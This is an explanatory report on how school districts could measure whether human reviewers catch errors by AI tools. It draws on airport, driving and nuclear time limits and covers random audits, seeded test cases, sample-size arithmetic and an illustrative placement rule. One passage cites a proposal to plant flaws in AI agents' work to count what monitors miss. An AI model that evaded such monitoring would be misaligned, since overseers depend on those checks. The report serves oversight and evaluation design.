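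The most useful idea may be to check every result of one kind and a random sample of the other. Laboratories confirm every abnormal slide and recheck a tenth of the negatives. The closest equivalent in the district would be for a second counsellor to independently review every placement the first one changed and a random tenth of those she approved, before any of them takes effect.

This would take 145 second reviews in each of Districts A and B, the two invented districts with 50 overrides each. In District A, the 95 rechecked approvals would include at most one wrong placement in a typical year. In District B, they would include about 17, and the check on overrides would find another 20 cases where the counsellor had changed a correct recommendation to a wrong one. District B would notice the problem unless the second counsellor had very poor judgment. Random rechecks are bad at finding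 rare errors, but a school with a bad tool and a weak reviewer may have errors common enough for rechecks to find.

Schools lack the laboratory's best source of reference judgements. When a Pap test suggests serious disease, a doctor can take a tissue sample, and the laboratory must compare its reading of the test with the biopsy report if it has one. The laboratory can also re-examine the cells on a five-year-old slide. A district can keep the file that its counsellor saw, but it has no test comparable to a biopsy for maths ability. A student who does well in the lower course might have done just as well in the advanced one, or might have failed it. Her later grades can't show which, because the placement itself affects what she learns.

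## How do security, driving and nuclear rules set time limits for people?

The laboratory rules limit how many slides a person examines in a day. Airports, carmakers and nuclear plants use shorter periods, because a screener can miss a gun in seconds and a driver may have to act almost at once. Some of their rules limit how long a person may keep watching before attention is likely to fade, while others set the minimum time a person must have to respond before anyone's safety depends on the response.

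### Twenty minutes at the X-ray screen

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), which sets detailed rules for airport security, people who screen bags by X-ray "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images". They must then stop reviewing images for at least ten minutes, though they can do another job at the checkpoint. A February amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449* (2026), did not change this limit.

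An inspector could check the limit from each screener's login and logout times. But the limit applies only when images arrive in an "uninterrupted flow", so a supervisor might argue that a short gap between passengers excused a longer session. The regulation also lets approved software clear a cabin bag without anyone looking at the image, though screeners must still resolve every alarm.

*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports an airport security expert's belief that the 20-minute limit came from laboratory studies of vigilance. In those studies, people watch for simple, isolated signals and often start to miss more of them after about 15 minutes. The limit doesn't come from research on X-ray screening, which is a different task because screeners search cluttered suitcases.

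Buser and colleagues tested longer screening sessions at an international airport for 18 weeks. They randomly assigned screeners to two groups and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. Of these, 22 could work for up to 60 minutes and 19 kept to the usual 20. When bags came at a low or average pace, the 60-minute group's detection rate stayed stable throughout the session. When bags came quickly, the screeners sped up as time went on and missed more.

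The researchers suggest that regulators consider allowing 30 or 40 minutes. Their evidence for a full hour is weaker, because screeners could stop whenever they felt tired and the average session lasted only 35 minutes. Those still working after 50 minutes were probably the ones who felt able to continue.

Two earlier studies also suggest that pace matters at least as much as time. *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, an earlier experiment by Buser's group, found no drop in performance over 60 minutes of a simulated task, with or without breaks, although breaks reduced distress. A 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez, described by Buser and colleagues, used records from a working airport. At more than 5.4 images a minute, screeners' detection rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, so the share they missed more than doubled. The EU's 20-minute rule limits the length of a session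 but not the number of bags per minute.

### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Real weapons are so rare in luggage that an airport can't use them to measure how many a screener misses. Threat image projection solves this by inserting a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, or by showing a stored image of a whole bag that contains a weapon. Each of these images is a seeded case, a test case with a known answer placed among real ones.

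The EU regulation forbids any hint that a test image is coming. Afterwards, the machine displays a message saying whether the screener caught the fictional weapon, missed it, or raised an alarm when there was no test image. If she caught or missed one, she sees the image again with the message, so she can also learn from a miss. She logs in with her own identifier, and the system must be able to store her results for at least 12 months. If the airport uses images of whole bags, the library must be large enough that she is unlikely to see the same image again within a year.

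In the airport study, about one image in 45 contained a fictional weapon. People miss more of what they rarely see, so showing them weapons more often should help. The test images also give the airport a detection rate for each screener, but not a very precise one. The average screener in the 20-minute group saw 175 test images over the study. If she really catches 90% of weapons, luck could easily put her measured rate anywhere between 86% and 94%. After one month, the range would be roughly 81% to 99%, so a manager needs many months of results to identify weak screeners.

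EU rules require an evaluation of each airport screener every six months, and trainers use the results to address her weaknesses. At many airports, a screener who falls below a minimum detection rate must take extra training and pass a test before she can return to the screen. The regulation's published chapter on equipment doesn't give a minimum detection rate.

Screeners also have to pass a separate image test to keep their certification. Since January 1, 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920* (2025) has required this test to contain images of varying difficulty that cover all the relevant types of prohibited item. The aviation authority runs the test or appoints a body that is fully independent of the screeners' employers. These rules make it harder for an employer to report good results by setting an easy test. A screener who doesn't complete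 recertification within a reasonable time, normally three months at most, loses the right to do the work.

It is less clear whether fictional weapons make screeners better at finding real ones. In the airport study, the 20-minute group got constant feedback but showed no measurable improvement in detection. Those screeners had nearly three years' experience on average, so they may already have learned what the feedback could teach them. The detection rates are useful only if they show how well someone finds real weapons.

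If an inserted picture looks artificial, a screener could learn to spot the editing instead of the gun, which would make the test less valid. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) examined such visual flaws for this reason. A screener can also raise her detection rate by sending more bags for a hand search. The airport study recorded how many bags each person rejected, but not how many of those bags contained something prohibited, so it couldn't calculate how often screeners rejected harmless bags.

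### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate by themselves. It has been in force since January 22, 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020). The first version allowed up to 60 km/h in a single lane, mainly for traffic jams, according to *ALKS* by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. A later version allows 130 km/h and lane changes.

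The person in the driver's seat doesn't have to watch the road, but must be ready to take over. When the system approaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a "transition demand", a warning for the driver to take control, and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. It normally must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, but may start immediately after a severe fault. In ten seconds, a car covers about 170 metres at 60 km/h and 360 metres at 130 km/h.

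The ten seconds would be of little use to a sleeping driver, so the car must also check that the driver is available. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two signs of availability in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it hasn't, it warns the driver and issues a transition demand no more than 15 seconds later. Any film on the car's own screen stops when the demand begins. These checks can show that a driver is awake, but not that she understands the traffic around her.

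Experiments in driving simulators suggest that ten seconds is enough for most people to take back control, but not for everyone. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people to resume control on a motorway when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest took more than 20 seconds in both conditions.

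Drivers also need longer to drive well again than to take hold of the wheel. *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014) found that they needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily after automated driving. The ten-second minimum is defensible mainly because the car can keep driving while it waits and can stop if nobody responds. Without those abilities, a rule based on the median driver would leave the slowest drivers in serious danger. Even with them, a car that stops on a fast road is a hazard.

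### Thirty minutes in the control room

Nuclear regulators allow far more time. *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, advises that a plant's design should not rely on operators to start, adjust or switch off a safety system within about 30 minutes of the instruments showing that protection is needed. The instruments may show this some time after the fault itself.

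The designer has to show that the plant would stay within safe limits if operators did nothing for half an hour. This is stricter than training people to act quickly, because it allows for operators who might be confused, busy or looking at the wrong instrument. The guidance also covers actions they may take within that period.

American nuclear plants once depended more on quick human action. *Item B-17*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains that when the commission identified this problem in 1978, existing designs needed operators to respond to certain faults. After a pipe break, for example, staff at some plants had to switch the emergency cooling system by hand from injecting fresh water to recirculating it. The time they had depended on the size of the break, so no single time limit would have suited every accident.

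The nuclear industry's standard, ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), required designers to determine whether an action could be left to an operator. If there wasn't enough time, they had to automate the action or change the system. A plant's safety analysis may count on a human action only if the action meets the time requirements. ANSI's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) describes this as receiving "credit" for the action.

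The current edition of the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) covers how to identify, calculate, validate, track and document the time each action requires. A plant therefore needs evidence for each action it relies on and has to keep that evidence up to date.

A rule about when designers may rely on people doesn't stop people from intervening too early and making things worse. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the emergency cooling started automatically, but operators misunderstood the state of the reactor and reduced the flow of cooling water, and the core partly melted.

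### How much the numbers do by themselves

The three rules are useful because each number comes with a way to check the person or the design, and usually with a plan for what happens if the person fails. The numbers themselves are not precise measurements of human ability. The airport limit apparently came from research on another task, the slowest drivers need more than ten seconds, and the nuclear figure of 30 minutes is explicitly approximate.

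| | Baggage screening | Automated lane keeping | Nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | At most 20 minutes of continuous viewing, then at least 10 minutes off | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop | About 30 minutes before the design may rely on an operator (UK guidance) |
| Check | Fictional weapons and certification tests | Seat, belt and signs that the driver is available | Analysis of the design and validated times for human actions |
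| If the person fails | Feedback and retraining, but a real weapon may get through | The car stops | Automatic systems have already acted |

The checks test the person and the equipment together. Screeners see fictional weapons on the machine they use every day, at the pace of a real queue. A general exam in recognising weapons wouldn't show whether a poor display or a rush of passengers makes screeners miss more weapons.

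Baggage screening has the weakest fallback. A screener who misses a test image gets training, but the system can't detect when a screener misses a real gun. Cars and reactors can usually reach a safer state without human help, so their designers can plan for a person who doesn't respond.

### Which school decisions are similar?

A weapons alert resembles the driving case most closely, because the reviewer may have only seconds and can't choose when the alert arrives. The district could measure how long its safety staff take to answer unannounced test alerts, including at lunchtime and during evening games. If they often take five minutes, the district shouldn't count on them to stop a false alert before the police arrive.

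The hard part is deciding what should happen if nobody answers. A car can stop if its driver doesn't respond, but a school has no equally safe default. Calling the police automatically could bring armed officers to a student with a bag of chips, as happened in Baltimore County even though staff had cancelled the alert in time. Letting the alert expire could mean ignoring a real gun. Passing an unanswered alert to a second trained reviewer would reduce both risks, but somebody still has to decide what happens if that reviewer doesn't answer either.

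Self-harm alerts usually allow more time, but they can arrive at any hour. A counsellor who works 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. on weekdays covers 40 of the week's 168 hours. If monitoring software runs all week, a plan that relies on her to read each alert within an hour will fail for most of the week. By the nuclear standard, the district could claim this review only for the hours when it has shown that someone can do it. For the rest, it would need an on-call rota or a warning to families that nobody is reading the alerts. Automatically calling the police instead is risky, since some students in Florida were involuntarily hospitalised after such alerts.

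Grades and course placements are different because they can almost always wait. A school doesn't need a ten-second rule for an essay, and it has a safe default that a weapons alert lacks, because the software can withhold the grade or placement until a person has reviewed it. The exception is when there is a real deadline. If the counsellor in the invented district hasn't reached 80 of the 1,000 files by the first day of term, those students still need a maths class. The district could give them the course their previous teacher recommended and review them in the first two weeks. If it used the AI tool's recommendation instead, decisions would take effect unreviewed whenever the reviewer was late.

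The airport's 20-minute limit would also make little sense for a counsellor who spends seven minutes on each file, because she has time to think and can pause whenever she likes. It becomes more relevant if she approves a placement every ten seconds. Six a minute is slightly faster than the pace at which Meuter and Lacherez saw airport screeners begin to miss more. A student's file also takes longer to understand than a picture of a suitcase. A break every 20 minutes might keep her more alert, but she would still have only ten seconds for each student.

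## How could a district test whether its reviewers catch errors?

A school district can test its reviewers in two ways. In a random audit, it has other people redo a random sample of finished decisions, which shows how many are still wrong after review. It can also plant cases with known errors, called seeded cases, much as airports insert fictional weapons into X-ray images, and count how many of the errors a reviewer corrects. Exam boards in England already use versions of both tests on their markers.

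### A random audit, step by step

For the invented district's 1,000 maths placements, an audit could run as follows:

1. Someone other than the counsellor lists all 1,000 finished placements and picks the sample with a random number generator. She keeps the settings so that an inspector can repeat the draw.
2. An assistant copies each chosen file as it stood on the day of the decision. He removes the tool's recommendation, the counsellor's choice and anything that happened later, such as the student's grades in the new course.
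3. Two experienced maths teachers study each file separately and write down a course.
4. If they disagree, a third teacher who hasn't seen their answers decides. The district records how often this happens.
5. The district compares the teachers' course with the one the student got. It counts placements that were too hard and too easy separately, and offers the affected students a move.

The method of settling disagreements between markers can bias the result. *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, describes English exam boards having pairs of examiners mark the same answer without seeing each other's marks. Under one approach, the senior examiner's mark stands; under another, the student gets the higher mark unless the two are too far apart. Using the higher mark is generous to students, but it would make a poor reference judgement because a tool that marked fairly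 would look too harsh.

The district should also decide what counts as a pass before it draws the sample, or it could excuse almost any result afterwards. Houston Forensic Science Center's *HFSC Quality Manual* (2025) requires the crime laboratory to do this when it tests its own staff. The laboratory must also keep a record of the expected results, its evaluation of the actual results, and what it did about any unexpected ones.

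### How many decisions to check

Suppose the teachers find no errors in the sample. This doesn't prove that there are none among the other placements. If a share *p* of all decisions is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *p*, the district needs a sample large enough to push that chance down to 5%:

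*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

| Error rate to rule out | Decisions to check, if none is wrong |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The formula assumes a very large number of decisions. With 1,000 placements, the sample needed to rule out a 2% error rate falls only to about 138. The sample size depends mainly on the error rate the district wants to rule out and much less on its number of students. A rule that sets a fixed percentage therefore makes the sample too small in small districts and perhaps too large in large ones. A 10% sample is 20 decisions in a district that makes 200, and 1,000 in a district that makes 10,000.

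A district can have an error rate below 2% and still fail to get a clean sample. District A, the better of the two invented districts, has ten wrong placements in 1,000, or 1%, and a sample of 138 has a 78% chance of including at least one of them. Finding one would mean only that the sample can't rule out an error rate above 2%, not that the rate is that high. The district could allow one error, but it would then have to check about 215 placements for the same confidence. It has to choose between these options in advance. If it could draw a new sample after every failure, it would eventually get a clean one.

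A 10% recheck is fairly good at showing that errors exist, but it finds few of them. If 20 of the 1,000 placements are wrong, a random 100 will contain two of them on average, and there is an 88% chance that it will contain at least one. About 18 of the 20 students will stay in the wrong course unless the district looks for a cause. If both errors in the sample involve students who transferred from another state, for example, the district could check every transfer student's file.

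The same audit can also measure the tool's error rate. Once the teachers have finished, the district can count how many of the recommendations it hid from them were wrong. It can then compare this rate with how often the counsellor overrides the tool. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software testing, argues that someone who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero isn't reviewing it. The comparison makes the override rate more informative, but a counsellor could override the tool as often as it errs and still reject many correct recommendations.

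### Seeded cases

A district can learn little about a reviewer from an audit if the tool rarely makes mistakes. In District B, a sample of 138 placements would include about 28 wrong recommendations, of which the counsellor would have corrected about four. That would be enough to show that the counsellor misses most errors. In District A, the sample would include only about seven wrong recommendations. If the counsellor had corrected six of them, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 97%.

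A district can use seeded cases to give reviewers more errors to catch. Two teachers choose some files and agree on the right course for each. A test coordinator attaches a wrong recommendation to some files and the right one to others, then mixes them in with the counsellor's real work over several weeks. The coordinator records the counsellor's decisions and removes the seeded cases before any placement takes effect.

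If the counsellor corrects 40 of 50 seeded errors, her measured detection rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 89%. If she corrects 160 of 200, it is again 80%, but the interval narrows to about 74% to 85%. These figures come from the Wilson formula, where *r* is the measured rate and *n* the number of seeded errors:

[*r* + 1.92/*n* ± 1.96·√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + 0.96/*n*²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/*n*)

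Neither result would prove that she meets a minimum of 80%, because both intervals extend below it. She would have to correct 172 of 200 for the whole interval to be above 80%. A legislator who writes "at least 80%" should therefore say whether this applies to the measured rate or the bottom of the interval.

The test also needs many files with correct recommendations, to measure false overrides. If a reviewer leaves all of 50 correct recommendations alone, her false override rate could still be as high as 5.8%. To show that it is below 2%, the district would need 149 correct recommendations and no false overrides. The district can also have the teachers judge every real recommendation she changed, which takes less work because there are usually few of them.

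Rhead and colleagues warn that exam boards could improve their marking figures by choosing seeds that are easy to mark. A district could do the same by planting only obvious mistakes. The safest source of seeded errors is probably the tool's own past mistakes, found in earlier audits. The seeded errors should include recommendations in both directions and some files that experienced teachers found difficult.

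The number of seeded errors also matters. In English exam marking, seeds typically make up about 5% of the answers an examiner sees, and she should mark most of them as usual. If a placement tool is wrong 2% of the time and the district adds 50 wrong recommendations to 1,000 real ones, the error rate rises to nearly 7%. That could make errors easier to notice, so the test may overstate how many the counsellor catches in an ordinary year.

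A test does little for students unless the district acts on the result. According to Ofqual's *How GCSE and A Level marking works* (2026), an examiner who gives a seed a very different mark may have to stop until the board has retrained and checked her. The board may also check and correct her earlier marking. A school should likewise check and correct a counsellor's earlier decisions, because a counsellor who misses most of the seeded errors in May has probably approved some bad placements in April.

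Planted test cases can also reveal errors that never reach the reviewer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws throughout the work of AI agents and counting those that neither automatic monitors nor people catch. A school could give its dropout-prediction tool the file of a former student who dropped out. If the tool didn't flag it, the counsellor would never see the file, and the district would count this as a miss by the whole system.

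### Tests that reviewers recognise

People often work differently when they know they are being tested. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes a study in which the Centers for Disease Control, a US health agency, sent medical laboratories both announced and disguised tests. Most laboratories got perfect scores on the announced tests, but the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised ones. For announced tests, laboratories assigned their most experienced staff, analysed samples repeatedly or sent them to another laboratory.

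The article recommends telling staff that some cases will be tests, but not which ones. This seems fairer than keeping the whole programme secret, and it might encourage reviewers to treat every case as a possible test. However, reviewers can still recognise some tests. Dutch firearms examiners completed 779 real cases and 21 planted ones, and they recognised three of the planted ones because each combined cartridge cases from more than one gun, which was unusual for a single request.

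The Houston laboratory has run a much larger programme through a quality division that is separate from the sections it tests. *The Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2021) reports that the laboratory submitted 973 planted cases between September 2015 and December 2018. Analysts completed 901, all with satisfactory results, but recognised 51 of these as planted. Without those 51, the formula above would put the error rate below about 0.35% with 95% confidence. But this figure combines six kinds of forensic work, and it applies to real casework only if the planted cases were as difficult as real ones.

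A counsellor who knows her students may recognise a test case. In a small school, she would immediately notice a name she had never heard. The district could have counsellors from different schools review each other's files, at least during the test, but this would also remove the knowledge of students that may make them good reviewers. The district should also ask reviewers to report any case they suspect is a test, then calculate the detection rate with and without the ones they correctly identified as tests.

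### Keeping test cases off student records

Invented students can cause confusion if they end up in a timetable or a state report. The test coordinator should give them reserved identification numbers, and the software should block those numbers from the timetable, official reports and messages to parents. After the test, the coordinator can check the totals. If the counsellor handled 1,050 files, of which 50 were invented, there should be 1,000 placements.

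Exam boards test examiners with real students' answers that senior examiners have already marked. The student gets the senior examiners' mark, whatever the tested examiner decides. A district could do the same with some of its placements. Two teachers would first choose the student's course, and the counsellor would then review the file with a false recommendation attached. The teachers' choice would take effect, whatever the counsellor decided.

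This makes the test more realistic, and a missed error can't put the student in the wrong course. But the district's files would then contain a false statement about a real student. The district would have to label it as a test, keep it away from anyone making later decisions, and get legal advice on whether parents could ask to see it. For safety alerts, it is better to use an invented case, and the test alert must not be able to reach the police.

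### When experienced teachers disagree

Both tests depend on a reference judgement, and good markers often disagree. Rhead and colleagues used records from the summer 2017 exams in England to estimate how likely students were to get the "definitive" grade, the one based on the senior examiners' marks. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every qualification, the probability of getting either the definitive grade or one next to it was above 0.95. Sherwood notes in *Exam marking consistency* that the regulator has published these figures only once, in November 2018.

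Agreement between markers also varies widely for other kinds of work. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites published correlations (1 would be perfect) of 0.47 to 0.93 between first and second markers in UK psychology degrees. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 people rated recordings of language learners. The correlation averaged 0.39 between two raters and about 0.6 between one rater and the whole group's view. Two teachers may be too few to produce a reliable reference for such a subjective task.

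The answer key for a seeded case can also be wrong. *Estimation of inter-rater reliability* (2013) found cases in which most markers disagreed with the official mark. If five careful counsellors all "miss" the same seeded error, the district should ask the reference teachers to recheck the file before it retrains anyone. The paper also found that markers agreed more on questions worth fewer marks, so a district can test the scoring of short answers more precisely than that of essays.

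Even a few mistakes in the reference judgements can make a strict limit impossible to test. Suppose the teachers choose the wrong course for 3% of files, regardless of whether the counsellor was right. If they rechecked all 1,000 placements in District A, they would report about 39 errors instead of the real ten. In District B, they would report about 209 instead of 190. The audit would still easily show that District B was worse, but District A could never show that its error rate was below 2%.

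The district can reduce this problem by letting the teachers say that either course would be defensible. It should then publish two figures, one that counts those placements as errors and one that doesn't, along with how often the two teachers initially disagreed. If they disagreed on 15 files in 100, readers would know not to take a measured difference of one or two percentage points seriously.

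Using another AI model as the reference would save the teachers' time, but that model might make the same mistakes as the placement tool and so confirm them. Corsi and colleagues had three models mark 761 undergraduate assignments. All three gave the weakest work too many marks and the strongest too few, so combining their marks didn't remove the error.

### Small schools and small groups of students

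A school with only 40 placements a year would find it simpler to check them all, because sampling can't save much work. If two of the placements are wrong, an error rate of 5%, the auditors have to check 31 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

Small schools could instead combine their results, but the combined rate can hide one school's high error rate. Suppose ten schools with 40 placements each have 20 errors in total, or 5%. All 20 could be in one school, where half of the students would be in the wrong course. A school could also combine several years of its own results, as long as the tool, the counsellor and the placement criteria haven't changed much.

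Results from elsewhere aren't a good substitute for a district's own test. Corsi and colleagues found that the best agreement between AI and human marks, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, and that no model was best at all three. The results of a neighbour's audit might therefore not apply to a school's own students.

A district-wide sample also provides little information about errors concentrated in one group. Suppose all ten of District A's wrong placements are among its 100 English learners, giving that group a 10% error rate. A random sample of 138 would include only about 14 English learners and one or two of the errors.

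To show that fewer than 5% of these 100 students are in the wrong course, the auditors would need to check 45 of them and find no errors. The district should therefore draw a separate sample from each group it is concerned about. It can't then simply combine the samples to get a district-wide rate, because English learners would be over-represented. Instead, it should multiply each group's error rate by that group's share of all students and add the results.

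### Retesting after a software update

An audit applies only to the version of the tool the district was using at the time. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had pairs of older and newer AI models from the same provider score the same Brazilian exam essays. All five version changes shifted the average score, by 19 to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The largest shift would have made a class look much weaker even if its students' writing had not changed. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, but every model scored each of the 977 essays three times.

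Sunkavalli also tested a warning system in which a school scores a fixed set of essays with the old and new versions, then checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the smallest shift required about 100. The school has to save the old scores before the update because it may lose access to the old version. During the study, a provider withdrew access to one of the models.

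Averages can miss changes that matter to individuals. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of AI models that score research proposals. One update made the scores more lenient on average but replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Ties may explain some of this, because 93% of the scores were identical. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), the acceptance rates of two AI models for research papers fell by 52 and 53 percentage points between the old and newer versions. The paper recommends checking any score threshold against current human decisions for each version. A district that turns a score into a course placement also uses a threshold, though neither experiment involved schools.

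A placement tool recommends a course instead of giving a score, so 20 files are too few to monitor it. If an update changes 5% of the recommendations, a set of 20 files will show no change 36% of the time. Rerunning the software costs little compared with paying teachers to review files, so the district could run the new version on all 1,000 of last year's files, then have the two teachers judge a random sample of those where the recommendation changed. With only two courses, each change either corrects a mistake or introduces one.

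The district should also test the counsellor again with seeded errors from the new version. She may have learned to spot the old version's usual errors, such as underrating students who changed schools, and the new version may make different ones. Langer and colleagues ask whether organisations should repeat such tests after every update or change of staff, but don't suggest a schedule. A sensible approach would be to run the fixed set regularly, in case the vendor doesn't announce an update, and to repeat the full test when the outputs change noticeably or a new reviewer starts.

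Some updates change what the tool does rather than how well it does it. Internet Policy Review's *University AI updates need renewed academic approval* (2026) imagines a university that approves a tool for drafting feedback. An update then lets the tool propose grades, which the lecturer confirms with a click. Earlier tests of the feedback would not show whether the lecturer catches wrong grades. The article notes that the EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system that has already had one, except for certain changes planned and documented in advance. It argues that universities should apply similar logic to their own approvals.

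### Which decisions have an answer to check?

| Decision | Possible reference judgement | Random audit | Seeded cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The mark two teachers agree on under a written marking scheme | Works well for short answers, less well for essays | Work well |
| Course placement | The course two teachers agree on under written criteria | Works if they usually agree | Work if the files look real |
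| Suspected cheating | Knowledge of how the student wrote the text | Rarely possible afterwards | Work for texts of known origin |
| Discipline | Agreement on the facts, at most | Can check the facts and evidence, but not settle whether the punishment was right | Work for factual errors, such as naming the wrong student |

Scoring and placement are the best decisions to test because the evidence is still in the file and other teachers can judge it again. With suspected cheating, there is often a true answer, but only the student may know it. Two teachers who reread an essay can agree that it looks machine-written and both be wrong, so their agreement can't confirm the original accusation.

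A district could still test reviewers with a mix of essays that volunteers wrote under supervision and essays that software produced. Research cited in Internet Policy Review used essays of known origin to test seven detectors, which on average wrongly labelled 61.3% of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. Those detectors are old, but the method would show how often a teacher who sees a high score accuses an honest writer. It would be less useful for cases where a student wrote an essay herself and had software correct the grammar, because whether she cheated depends on the teacher's rules.

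Errors in discipline decisions are even harder to measure. Auditors can check whether the software identified the right student, whether the message contained a threat, and whether anyone looked for other evidence. But two administrators who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether a bad joke deserves a suspension, and if they do agree, it may be because they share a prejudice about the student. A district could report how often its auditors would have chosen a different punishment, but it should call this a disagreement rate rather than an error rate.

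## What would a measurable rule look like for one district, and what would it cost?

Course placement is one of the few school decisions that other people can check afterwards, so it is a good place to try writing an oversight rule with numbers in it. The rule below is an illustration for the invented district and its 1,000 maths placements. No legislature, agency or school has proposed it.

### An illustrative rule

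1. The rule covers every ninth-grade maths placement for which the AI tool produces a recommendation. No placement takes effect until a counsellor has recorded a final choice.
2. The counsellor reads the student's file and records a course before the software shows her the recommendation. The software stores her first choice, the recommendation and her final choice, with the time of each.
3. A counsellor may decide at most six placements for each hour set aside for this work, and at most 30 a day.
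4. Before the school year starts, someone outside the counselling office draws 150 finished placements at random. Two maths teachers judge each file separately, without seeing any earlier choice. They may accept one course or both. A placement is wrong if both teachers reject it.
5. Each counsellor also receives 50 seeded cases with wrong recommendations, mixed in with her real files.
6. The district names the student groups it will report on in advance and audits at least 45 students from each, or all of them if there are fewer. It publishes the results for each group, and counts courses that were too hard and too easy separately.
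7. The district passes if no more than three of the 150 placements are wrong. A counsellor passes if she corrects at least 40 of her 50 seeded errors. If two or more placements in a group's sample are wrong, the teachers check up to 100 more from that group.
8. A counsellor who fails stops reviewing until she has retrained and passed a new test, and a colleague rechecks her placements. A district that fails suspends the tool and returns to human-only placement, unless the audit shows that the counsellors' first choices were worse than their final ones. In that case it keeps the tool and adds a second reviewer. Every student in a wrong course gets the offer of a move.

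The exception in the last clause matters because people may place students worse without the tool. The district can check whether they do by comparing the teachers' answers in the 150 audited files with the tool's recommendation, the counsellor's first choice and her final choice. A sample this size will reveal only large differences between the three.

### Where the numbers come from

| Number | Arithmetic or evidence | What the district still has to choose |
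|---|---|---|
| Six placements an hour, 30 a day | None yet. Ten minutes per file is a guess until the district times some real files | How much staff time a placement deserves |
| 150 audited, three wrong allowed | A district with 50 wrong placements in 1,000 would pass about 4% of the time | That 5% is too many wrong placements |
| 50 seeded errors, 40 corrected | A counsellor who catches 90% of errors would fail about 1% of the time, and one who catches 70% would pass about 8% of the time | That catching 80% is good enough |
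| 45 per group, two wrong | If 10 of 100 English learners are in the wrong course, 45 files will include at least two of them 98% of the time | Which groups to name, and how much inequality to accept |

The audit is meant to catch error rates of 5%, but a district needs a rate of about 1% to pass reliably. District A, with ten wrong placements in 1,000, would pass about 95% of the time, while a district with 20 would pass only about 65% of the time. Allowing more errors would be fairer to good districts, but the teachers would have to read more files to catch bad ones as reliably.

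The rule counts a placement as wrong only if both teachers reject it, because mistakes in the reference judgement can outnumber real errors when the error rate is low. If the teachers' agreed answer were wrong for 3% of files, District A would pass only about one time in seven. However, a placement that only one teacher considers clearly wrong doesn't count, so the district should also publish how often the two disagreed.

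### What makes a placement wrong

The teachers need written criteria, which may themselves include a numerical threshold. *Getting algebra placement right* (Kuhfeld, Long and Peters, 2026) counts a student as ready for eighth-grade algebra if her earlier maths score gives her at least a 50% chance of reaching proficiency on a state algebra exam. By this standard, about a quarter of seventh graders are ready. Nearly a quarter of the ready students whose schools offer the course don't take it in eighth grade.

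The link between the score and the chance of proficiency comes from data, but the 50% threshold is a choice. A district that required a 70% chance would classify some of the same placements as too hard.

Some evidence suggests that holding back a strong student does more harm than placing a weaker one in algebra early, at least for algebra scores. Kuhfeld and colleagues compared similar students who took algebra in eighth or ninth grade. Those in the top tenth scored five points higher if they took it early, about two-thirds of a year's growth. Students in the bottom half did about equally well either way. The comparison wasn't a randomised trial, and the researchers worked for NWEA, which makes the tests.

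Placement may affect more than scores. A handout from the US Education Department's Institute of Education Sciences (2026) cites a study in which students placed in advanced maths in seventh grade put in slightly less effort, according to their teachers, than students who weren't (a difference of 0.14 standard deviations). They also had slightly less confidence in their academic ability, but cooperated slightly more in maths. A district has to decide how to weigh such effects against higher scores. The illustrative rule treats both kinds of error equally, but a district could allow fewer of the kind it considers worse.

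### Counting the hours

| Task | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,000 files × 10 minutes | 167 |
| Random audit | 150 files × 2 teachers × 10 minutes | 50 |
| Seeded cases | 50 files × 10 minutes | 8 |
| Total | | 225 |

This is 13.5 minutes per student. Assuming staff time costs $50 an hour, the rule costs $11,250 a year. At 30 files a day, one counsellor would need 35 working days for the 1,050 real and seeded files, so she would have to start in spring.

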